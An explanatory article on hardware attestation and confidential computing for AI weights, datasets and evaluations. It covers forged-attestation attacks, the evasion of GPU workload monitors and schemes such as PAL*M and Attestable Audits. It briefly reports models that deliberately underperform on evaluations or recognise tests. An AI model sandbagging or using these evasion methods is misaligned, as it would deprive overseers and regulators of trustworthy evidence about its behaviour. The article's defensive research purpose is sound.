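Siddique ran the public example with two measurements, and the key service released the key only for the approved one. The example used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tested the decision rule but not the hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the whole demonstration runs as one ordinary Python program. The format's 91 public test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Opaque says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

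A released key is only as safe as the software that receives it. Siddique points out that if the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, attestation does not remove it. Pogorelec adds that an attacker who extracts the signing key from the chip can produce signatures that look the same as genuine ones.

Attestation also has to distinguish between programs running on the same server. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes servers that each run many programs. The launch measurement does not cover these programs, so two on the same server would present the same attestation, and either could obtain the other's key. The company's system therefore also identifies each program and the settings it starts with.

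Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could rewrite the release policy and decrypt the weights. A key service on the owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner has to build a secure service that checks attestations correctly. If the key service runs in a TEE, the key never has to leave protected memory, but this is difficult to engineer because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

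### What a promise not to keep data leaves unchecked

Most AI services offer a written policy instead of this kind of evidence. Under a zero data retention policy, a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, has a setting that limits requests to endpoints with such a policy. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. The setting protects customers only if the providers follow their policies.

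Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how researchers at the security company Dragos tested how providers treated prompts in practice by planting fake secrets in two million of them. The test ran from July to November 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, and used passwords, web addresses and cloud access keys that existed nowhere else. When someone tried to use one, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. They found intruders at three or more providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July.

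*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that at two of the three providers, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero retention. Separately, in a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, resellers could read and keep customers' prompts by turning on their logs. The same paper reports that an automated system at one Chinese AI laboratory extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

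On November 22, OpenRouter responded in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints. The 125 are not all proven violations, because some belonged to providers the researchers had flagged and others lost eligibility as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company will require assurances and validation before it restores any endpoint's eligibility, and it is adapting the researchers' method for continuous testing.

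A contract cannot stop an intruder, and it does not show the customer whether the provider's software complies. Kang cites MiniMax, an AI company whose security system saved links from prompts and later opened them, including links from requests that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. He also cites the software company Notion's disclosure that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contractual promise not to.

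Planted secrets can expose such failures, but they cannot confirm that a provider deletes its data, because researchers cannot detect a thief who copies a prompt but never tries the password in it.

Running a service in a TEE does not help if the operator turns the protection off. OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, but Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. The attacker entered through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

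## What hardware attestation takes on trust, and how it has failed

Even when a provider runs a TEE properly, a customer who relies on its quote is assuming several things that the quote cannot show:

- The manufacturer's signing keys are still secret and its firmware works correctly. Anyone with a stolen key can sign false reports that pass every check.
- The chip's design has no flaw that lets the hypervisor get past the isolation.
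- Nobody has tampered with the hardware. A quote covers firmware and software, so it would look the same if someone had attached a device to the server's memory.
- The manufacturer promptly revokes leaked keys and flawed firmware, and verifiers apply the changes.
- The verifier is independent of the provider, which could otherwise approve its own servers.

How risky these assumptions are depends on the adversary. A cloud customer fears a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Either one controls all the ordinary software but may never get near the server. A company that sends encrypted weights to a customer's data center fears the customer, who can open the machine at any time. A regulator checking compliance with a limit on AI training may also fear the machine's owner, and under an international agreement that owner could be a state with its own chip laboratories.

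Some blockchain networks face an even wider range of adversaries because, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail*, they accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is.

### Four attacks on servers

Researchers published four important attacks between October 2025 and November 2026: TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University; *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026); *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich; and *SKYFALL*, by a separate team from ETH Zurich and Google.

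| Attack | Missing guarantee | What the attacker must control | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Encryption that hides repeated values | The server's software, plus physical access to its memory | Signed false reports for Intel TDX |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Proof that memory is current | The server's software, plus one brief physical visit | Forged a launch measurement on Intel TDX and read protected memory |
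| Mior, November 2026 | Proof that the chip set up its protections correctly | The hypervisor, the startup firmware and an attached device such as a graphics card | Forged a launch measurement on AMD SEV-SNP, and read and changed protected memory |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Removal of data left inside the processor | The hypervisor | Read secrets from a virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how servers encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can't decrypt it directly but can recognize repeated values. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to work out the hardware-derived key that certifies attestation keys on an Intel server. They then used it to certify their own keys, which let them sign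 any TDX report they liked without running a TEE.

The server they took the key from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the customer's usual check for outdated firmware would not have helped. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one forged quote passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

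The attack also defeated GPU attestation without breaking NVIDIA's chip. Only the processor's quote ties a GPU's report to a particular server, so Chuang and colleagues could use a forged quote to present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They ran a language model's chat interface with no TEE protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

DDRop exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted with the right key, but not that it is the latest version. De Meulemeester and colleagues built a device from $159 worth of parts that silently blocks updates to memory, so the processor keeps using old values. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that earlier attacks on DDR5, the memory in current servers, could only observe traffic.

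On TDX, the researchers replaced the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's software then put the false measurement into a valid report. They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory, and restored the original settings, so a later attestation would show nothing unusual. A stronger optional mode of TDX would prevent this tampering with other customers' machines, but not the forged measurement.

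The Mior attack needs no added hardware in the memory slots. When an AMD server starts, a security processor on the chip fills in a table that records the owner of each page of memory. The researchers left part of this table unset while the startup appeared to finish normally. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, and AMD's security processor signed the copied measurement.

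The team tested Mior on a single AMD Zen 5 chip. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no setup to test them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) described an earlier attack that also forged AMD reports using only software. AMD's fix for that attack does not stop Mior.

Skyfall is an attack that exposes secrets but does not forge attestation reports. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's data stays in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and the hypervisor can recover it. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. They made the theft easier by altering the machine to pause while it was using the key, though they say a real attacker could reach the same point without the alteration. Such a leak can harm a customer as much as a forged report, because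 it exposes data that the customer sent only after a successful check.

### Fixes that arrive late, and keys that cannot change

Intel and AMD have treated physical attacks differently from software attacks. In reply to TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position and listed the affected processors, including fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel told them an update could not repair the memory encryption on existing chips.

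AMD's firmware fix for Mior and its processor update for Skyfall are both dated August 12. But The Hacker News reported on November 13 that server makers would get the full platform firmware for Skyfall that month and for Mior only in December. Server makers then have to pass it on to their customers. Until they do, a server can be open to attack even if its owner has installed every available update.

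A fix also does little to protect a remote customer whose verifier still accepts unfixed servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the bulletin on the attack that preceded Mior, therefore lists a minimum firmware version for each processor family. A verifier should reject any report that shows an older version.

Even the reported firmware version can be false. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found a flaw that would let a cloud provider convince a third party that a virtual machine was running on up-to-date firmware when it was not. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its signing keys. Anyone who has that secret can calculate the key for a firmware version that the machine is not running, so requiring a minimum version no longer protects the customer.

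### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An attacker may not need to forge anything. In July 2026, publicity about a flaw in attested connections drew attention to the link between the customer and the server. When a browser opens an ordinary secure connection, the server presents a certificate that identifies it by name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two protocols in which the server instead sends attestation evidence, which identifies the software on a machine but not whose machine it is.

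Suppose an attacker sits between a hospital and its AI provider. The hospital sends a nonce, and the attacker forwards it to a genuine server. The server returns genuine evidence containing the nonce, and the attacker passes that evidence back to the hospital. Every signature and measurement is correct, but the hospital then encrypts its patient records for the attacker's machine.

The usual defense is to bind the evidence to the connection, as the hospital did earlier with the connection's public key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven such methods and none prevented relay attacks. The affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Meta's tie between attestation and encryption keys is therefore weaker protection against a relay than it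 appears.

According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a relay attack requires both intercepting traffic and having access to suitable binding material, meaning whatever ties the evidence to the connection. If the binding is only a nonce, the attacker can forward it, but if it is a public key, the customer is relying on the matching private key never leaving the attested machine.

The same document describes a diversion attack, in which an attacker who has obtained the attestation key of any machine, anywhere, can impersonate a particular provider's server. This works because the evidence does not show which provider owns the machine. TEE.fail has since shown that extracting such a key is practical.

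Developers reacted quickly. A timeline in the August version of IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) shows that an industry consortium archived its vulnerable code on July 22 and that the underlying proposal's authors withdrew it a day later. But the September version finds that the successor proposal is also open to relay attacks, because its binding includes no secret that only the two ends share.

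*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that one way of binding attestation to a connection needs replacing but that confidential computing as a whole is not broken. The flaw does leave the chip's isolation intact, but that does not help a customer whose data has gone to another machine. In a talk on *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar suggested that evidence sent during the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection, may never be enough by itself. He and his colleagues propose sending it after the handshake, once both ends have the keys that will protect the data. Researchers are still analyzing that design.

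### How well the replies hold up

Chipmakers can fairly say they never promised to resist every physical attack. But Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Much of the disagreement comes from how companies use the technology. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centers whose operators provide physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting an operator.

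Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center's physical security but worries about a hacked hypervisor, but it leaves out the main threat for a regulator who suspects the owner. The exclusion also doesn't apply to Mior or Skyfall, which attack from software that SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. AMD itself does not always follow it. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offers updates, as an extra precaution, against an attack that requires physical access.

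ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but can make attacks by the host or other tenants harder.

Large cloud companies protect their servers well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. An outsider would have great difficulty attaching a device to a server there. But the article estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about $1,000 and 15 minutes, so most of the protection comes from the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues point to rogue technicians and to tampering before the server reaches the building, neither of which requires getting past the guards.

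Government demands are harder to guard against. The Ritual employee's article notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The article speculates that a government could also compel a chipmaker to hand over keys, but gives no evidence that this has happened. It quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who sees the purpose of confidential computing as making forced disclosure "technically too expensive" rather than removing the need to trust the host.

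**Known sites.** A normal TDX quote does not show where the server is. According to the same article, someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce an attestation that looks like one from Google's cloud. Intel has specified a remedy, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When the article appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

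Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, instead sends people to confirm that a particular provider has a particular machine. This doesn't require the operator's signature, but it is slow because people have to check each processor. Chuang and colleagues also suggest that customers accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

Such checks would stop an attacker who uses a server at home or a key stolen from one, but they again require trust in the operator. A reader of the article asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The reply was that these companies can currently provide physical custody, but that government pressure remains a problem. Knowing the site is less useful to a regulator, since the company under inspection may own it.

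An attacker may need to defeat only one company's chips even when a verifier requires evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA. In the TEE.fail attack, the GPU's report was genuine, but only the Intel-attested software connected it to the right computer, so breaking Intel's side was enough. A second vendor adds real protection only if its evidence independently identifies the machine.

Another option is to run the same job on separate machines from different makers and compare the answers. The article by Ritual's employee argues that one honest operator is enough to reveal a wrong result, but every operator who holds a secret could also leak it. The same is true of chips, so duplicating the job makes a false answer easier to detect at the expense of the privacy of the prompt and weights.

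**Freshness checks.** The processor could keep a protected record of what each part of memory should contain and reject old values. Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected against replayed data, but Chuang and colleagues report that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server design supports a terabyte. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the older design's limit by a factor of more than 270. *TEE Anchor* says Intel discontinued the older design partly for performance reasons and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. Freshness checks would address DDRop, but not a flaw such as Skyfall, where the attacker reads data inside the processor.

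### Evidence from outside the chip

A regulator who doubts a chip's report can look for independent evidence, such as the electrical current the chip draws. A GPU draws current in different patterns when it trains a model, answers prompts or sits idle. An inspector can measure this from outside, without relying on the GPU's software or keys.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops around a cable. In the test, the operator had declared that the GPU would only be idle or answer prompts, and training was prohibited. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to current from the permitted work and used it to flag anything that looked different, so the inspector doesn't need examples of prohibited training or a list of the tricks an operator might try.

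The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor while the GPU alternated between declared work and hidden training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if every GPU in a 10,000-GPU data center produced false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour, so a large site would need some way to combine or filter them. The method is also narrower than attestation, since it can detect that a GPU is training when it should not be but does not identify the weights used to answer a customer's prompt.

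Its main weakness is that the monitor compares all other activity with a recording of permitted work, which may be incomplete or corrupted. An incomplete recording causes obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. A corrupted recording can go unnoticed. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the recording, the monitor may later treat training as normal, with no false alarms on declared work to reveal the problem. The inspector therefore needs to verify independently what the GPU is doing during the recording, for example by supplying the workload and supervising the run.

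## Measuring weights, datasets and tests inside protected hardware

A quote covers weights that load after launch only if the approved software also hashes them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments hash these weights.

The software loads the weights into protected memory, where the server's owner should not be able to change them, and hashes them there. It also hashes the settings, the input and the output, and adds the name of the operation, such as "fine-tune" or "evaluate". As with the GPU's report, it can list everything in a manifest and put the manifest's hash in the quote.

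The verifier still has to know that the software computes the hash itself, because a program that copied a hash from a settings file would produce a quote that passes the same checks.

Laminator, the 2024 system by Duddu and colleagues, was an early version of this approach. It used Intel's SGX, an older technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Separate programs measured datasets, trained models, tested them and ran them for users. The verifier kept a list of the claims each program could support, so a quote from the dataset program could not be used to support a claim about accuracy. Laminator read and hashed each input file in one step, so the server's owner could not swap the file between reading and hashing. But the largest model it was tested with had only 14.7 million parameters, and everything ran without a GPU.

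### Why one model can have many hashes

A hash identifies an exact sequence of bytes, and providers often change the bytes that make up a model's weights. Quantization, for example, rounds the weights so that each uses less memory. The rounded model may give similar answers, but its hash is completely different from the original's.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that alters a model's behavior without changing its original weights. A verifier who checked only the original weights would find the expected hash even if an adapter had made the model stop refusing dangerous requests. The software therefore has to measure both the original weights and the adapter.

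Large models also need to be sharded, or split across several files or GPUs. The weights stay the same, but each piece has its own hash. A Merkle tree can combine these hashes into one root hash, but everyone must split the model the same way to get the same root.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that every such change requires a new measurement. They estimate that hashing 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each would take an ordinary processor 50 to 100 hours.

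Hashing is slow partly because SHA-256 works through a file block by block, and each step needs the result of the previous one. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT-2 XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, can take 26 seconds on a CPU. Their system moves the work to the GPU, which hashes many blocks at once and then combines the results. This made checking up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets.

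Sentry hashes the weights after they arrive in the GPU's memory, so it works even when a server sends them directly from disk, bypassing the CPU. It can also hash each layer separately, so if a company says it fine-tuned only the last few layers, an auditor can check that the hashes of the others have not changed.

### How PAL\*M measures an operation

In January 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues extended Laminator's approach to large generative models with PAL\*M. PAL\*M involves four parties. The prover is the provider together with its server, and the initiator is whoever requests an operation, such as a customer or an auditor. The verifier checks the evidence, possibly much later, and a trusted authority supplies the reference values.

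When an auditor asks a provider to test a secret model, the auditor sends the name of the operation, a challenge and the test set, and the provider supplies the model. PAL\*M's software, running in a TDX virtual machine, loads and measures the inputs, runs the test on the GPU and measures the score. It then obtains a quote covering all of this, which the auditor can pass to any number of verifiers.

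| Operation | What PAL\*M measures | What the quote supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The original model, the settings, the training data, any existing adapter and the resulting model | The new model came from the old one through training on this data |
| Quantization | The original model, the settings, the method and the resulting model | The smaller model came from the original by this method |
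| Evaluation | The model, the test set and the score | The model got this score on this test |
| Single answer | The model, the prompt and the answer | The model gave this answer to this prompt |
| Chat session | The model, the latest prompt and answer, and the whole conversation | The answer came from this model, given everything said before |

PAL\*M also measures the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, because a different tokenizer would change the model's input. Whenever an operation uses a GPU, the software adds the GPU's own attestation.

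The verifier usually isn't present when the operation runs, so it cannot send a nonce. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest using a timestamp instead. But when a quote covers a single answer, a provider could run the same prompt ten times and keep only the quote for the best answer. To prevent this, they propose that verifiers publish nonces that expire, or accept only quotes that cover a whole chat session.

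### Measuring data that arrives in random order

A training dataset may not fit in protected memory. PAL\*M's test machine had 128 gigabytes of memory, while the Pile, a collection of training text, takes up more than 800. The data therefore stays on a disk that the server's owner controls. If the software hashed the dataset first and read it again during training, the owner could change records between the two reads.

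PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as it is read for training. Training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on their order, so PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order.

A toy version gives each record a number and adds the numbers modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The values 17, 45 and 60 add up to 122, which leaves 21. Reading them in the order 60, 17, 45 also gives 21. If the owner replaces the 45 with a 50, the result is 26, so the verifier can tell that something has changed.

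This version is easy to cheat. The values 16, 46 and 60 also give 21, so an owner who alters one record can alter another to compensate. Even replacing records at random would work about once in 101 attempts. A secure scheme has to turn each record into an unpredictable number and combine these numbers so that finding another set with the same result is impractical.

Sentry does this with sums. It turns each block of data into a long list of numbers and adds the lists position by position. PAL\*M multiplies instead:

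H = h(1, d₁) × h(2, d₂) × … × h(n, dₙ) mod p

Here d₁ is the first record in the dataset, h turns a record and its position into a large number, and p is a 2,048-bit prime number. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody has published a practical method at this size.

Without the position, the owner could swap records 1 and 3 when the software requests them, and the product would stay the same. The swap would change the order of training, which can affect what the model learns. Because PAL\*M includes the requested position, the swap changes the product.

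The method detects tampering but does not prevent it, because the model has trained on the altered data by the time the verifier sees the wrong value. The software also has to read every record exactly once, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for operations that use only part of a dataset.

If a trusted authority has published only an ordinary hash of the dataset, PAL\*M can compute both kinds of hash and sign a statement that they come from the same data. This took about five and a half minutes for 1% of BookCorpus, a large collection of books, but the provider needs to do it only once.

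### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on an Intel TDX server with one NVIDIA H100. They ran each operation in confidential mode with and without PAL\*M's measurements, so the overheads below exclude the overhead of confidential mode itself. In the rows that involve a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without measurements | With measurements | Extra time |
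|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 seconds | 812.9 seconds | 5.1% |
| Training GPT-2 from scratch | 401.2 minutes | 425.0 minutes | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 12.8% |
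| Calculating a statistic for all of BookCorpus | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 74% |
| One prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

The paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations. This is the extra time divided by the longer total rather than the original time, which lowers the percentage. Even so, the Llama test and chat session were slightly higher, at 11.2% and 11.4%. With the study's two smaller models, a chat session took 4% and 7% longer.

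The multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, regardless of the operation. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but it adds a lot to computing a simple statistic, which takes less than 4 milliseconds per record. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the software can hash it once with an ordinary hash, which reduces the extra time for the statistic from 74% to 0.02%.

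A single prompt is slow to attest because the software hashes all 15 gigabytes of weights for one answer, which takes 27 of the 29 extra seconds. In a chat session, the same hashing covers 50 answers.

### What the formal check covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Tamarin confirmed that the verifier would never accept a quote with the wrong software, inputs or output, even if an attacker controlled the hypervisor, the disk and the network. A separate handwritten proof shows that getting false records past the multiset hash would require finding two datasets with the same hash.

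The Tamarin analysis assumes that signatures and hashes are secure and that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly. An attacker who can forge TDX quotes, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could forge PAL\*M's evidence too. PAL\*M's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. PAL\*M also assumes that the weights fit in the GPU's memory, and it does not yet cover training across several machines, which is how companies train the largest models.

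### What a hash tells someone who cannot see the weights

A customer cannot learn how a model behaves from a hash such as 9c4e… alone. The hash becomes useful when someone the customer trusts tests the model and signs a statement such as "the model with the hash 9c4e… refused 92% of the dangerous requests in test T". If a later answer comes with a quote containing the same hash, the customer knows that the tested model produced it. Duddu and colleagues add certificates in which outside organizations vouch for the quality of the test data.

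*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce such signed test results when the provider and the auditor do not trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test secret so that the provider cannot train the model on the questions.

Each side checks the attestation of a fresh TEE and sends its encrypted data there. The TEE runs the test, releases only the overall result, and signs it together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The signed result goes into a transparency log. When a customer later uses the model in another TEE, the software there compares the hash of the weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

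The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers used a quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B. This model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the original model on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the processor without an enclave.

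Most of this gap comes from the lack of a GPU rather than attestation, since the enclave only about doubled the cost of running on a CPU. In PAL\*M, testing the same Llama model on an H100 took a minute longer with measurements than without. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Their design also lets a provider quantize a model inside a TEE and obtain proof that the smaller version came from the larger one. The provider can then have the smaller version tested and offer the larger one to customers. But the two versions may behave differently, so the smaller version's safety score may not apply to the larger one. In the researchers' tests, the quantized model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly and the original 58.9%, though the original also had room for longer prompts.

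A signed score also has all the weaknesses of the test that produced it. The quantized model's MMLU score varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across three setups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's text generation. A provider could repeat the test and publish only the best result unless the rules require it to log every run.

Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Keeping the questions secret stops the provider from training on them, but the model may still recognize a test and behave differently. The hash cannot be used to detect this, because the same weights produce both kinds of behavior.

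### When the weights change after the check

A provider can avoid PAL\*M's delay of nearly half a minute by hashing the weights once and reusing the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model and its adapter at startup and uses that hash for every later answer, so its quotes would not reveal a change to the weights after startup.

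An intruder in the virtual machine or a fault in the GPU's memory could cause such a change. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of the memory so rapidly that it disturbs neighboring cells and flips bits it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU and reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits.

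In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported in *GPUThor* that they had caused bit flips on four models of workstation GPU. On the one card where they could turn on error correction, some errors still got through, including one that the card wrongly recorded as repaired.

The attack does not undermine the attestation of current data-center GPUs. The affected cards predate NVIDIA's confidential mode, and the researchers found no bit flips on the cards they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type in the H100. The attacker must also run a program on the same GPU. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports the researchers' advice to avoid sharing GPUs between customers, restrict untrusted programs and watch the error counts. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand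 errors.

Hashing the weights again while the model runs would catch a change that lasts until the next check. Spoczynski and Melara propose doing this on the GPU, and one of their examples repeats the check every 30 seconds. They estimate that a GPU could check 100 gigabytes in seconds, while an ordinary processor can take several minutes. An attacker who knew the schedule could still alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next.

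They also suggest checking only a random sample when there is too much data to hash in full. This works poorly against small changes. If an attacker has altered one of a model's 10,000 blocks, checking 100 random blocks would miss the change 99% of the time.

The checking program needs protection too, since an intruder who controls it can make it report the old hash. Spoczynski and Melara expect tamper-proof checks only with TDX Connect, Intel's technology for bringing GPUs and other devices inside the protected area. Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before the weights reach GPU memory and that the person running Sentry is honest. Sentry can therefore protect a company from a poisoned download, but it cannot prove to an outsider that the company is still running the same weights.

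## Signed measurements of a model's internal health

A hash of the weights identifies a model but does not show how it is currently behaving. *The Model State Attestation Framework* (Fields, 2026) proposes that providers also sign measurements of the model's internal condition. Fields self-published the paper in February 2026. MAI-1, a draft specification that turns the idea into required data fields, appeared the same month.

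The measuring program runs in a TEE and signs its results with a key that never leaves the TEE. At MAI-1's strictest level, for regulated, insured and government systems, it takes and signs a measurement for every answer. For other commercial systems, it must do so at least once an hour.

### Five measures and three colors

| Measure | Condition | What a breach would indicate | Status after a breach |
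|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the outputs | At or above a minimum | The model gives much the same answer to every prompt | Red |
| Gradient stability | At or below a maximum | Small changes in the weights grow instead of dying out | Yellow or red, depending on size and duration |
| Drift from a baseline | At or below a maximum | The model's behavior has moved away from what the provider validated | Yellow, then red if it lasts |
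| Structural coherence | Between two limits | The model's internal representations have become too similar or too fragmented | Yellow near a limit, red beyond it |
| Chip temperature | At or below a maximum | Heat may be flipping bits in the GPU's fast memory | Red |

Green means every measure is within its limits, and yellow calls for closer monitoring. Red must trigger an intervention, such as suspending the model, restoring a verified copy or calling in a person. Overheating also invalidates the other measurements, since they come from the same chip. Measuring temperature is optional below the strictest level.

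Entropy describes how evenly a model's outputs are spread over the possible ones. If output *i* has probability pᵢ, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result, in bits, is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common.

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current distribution P and the baseline Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

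Coherence uses a quantity called Dirichlet energy. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation. To calculate the energy, the measuring program links related inputs, squares the distance between the representations in each linked pair, and adds up the squares. If three inputs in a chain have the representations 0, 1 and 3, the energy is 1² + 2² = 5. If all three representations collapse to the same value, the energy is zero and the model can no longer distinguish the inputs.

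### A loan model whose numbers change

Suppose a bank's model sorts loan applications into "approve", "refer to a person" and "reject". During validation, the shares were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A few months later, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy has fallen to about 1.16 bits, and the divergence from the baseline is

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.14 bits

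The same model's status would be red if the minimum allowed entropy were 1.2 bits, but green if the minimum were 1.0 bits and the maximum allowed drift were 0.2.

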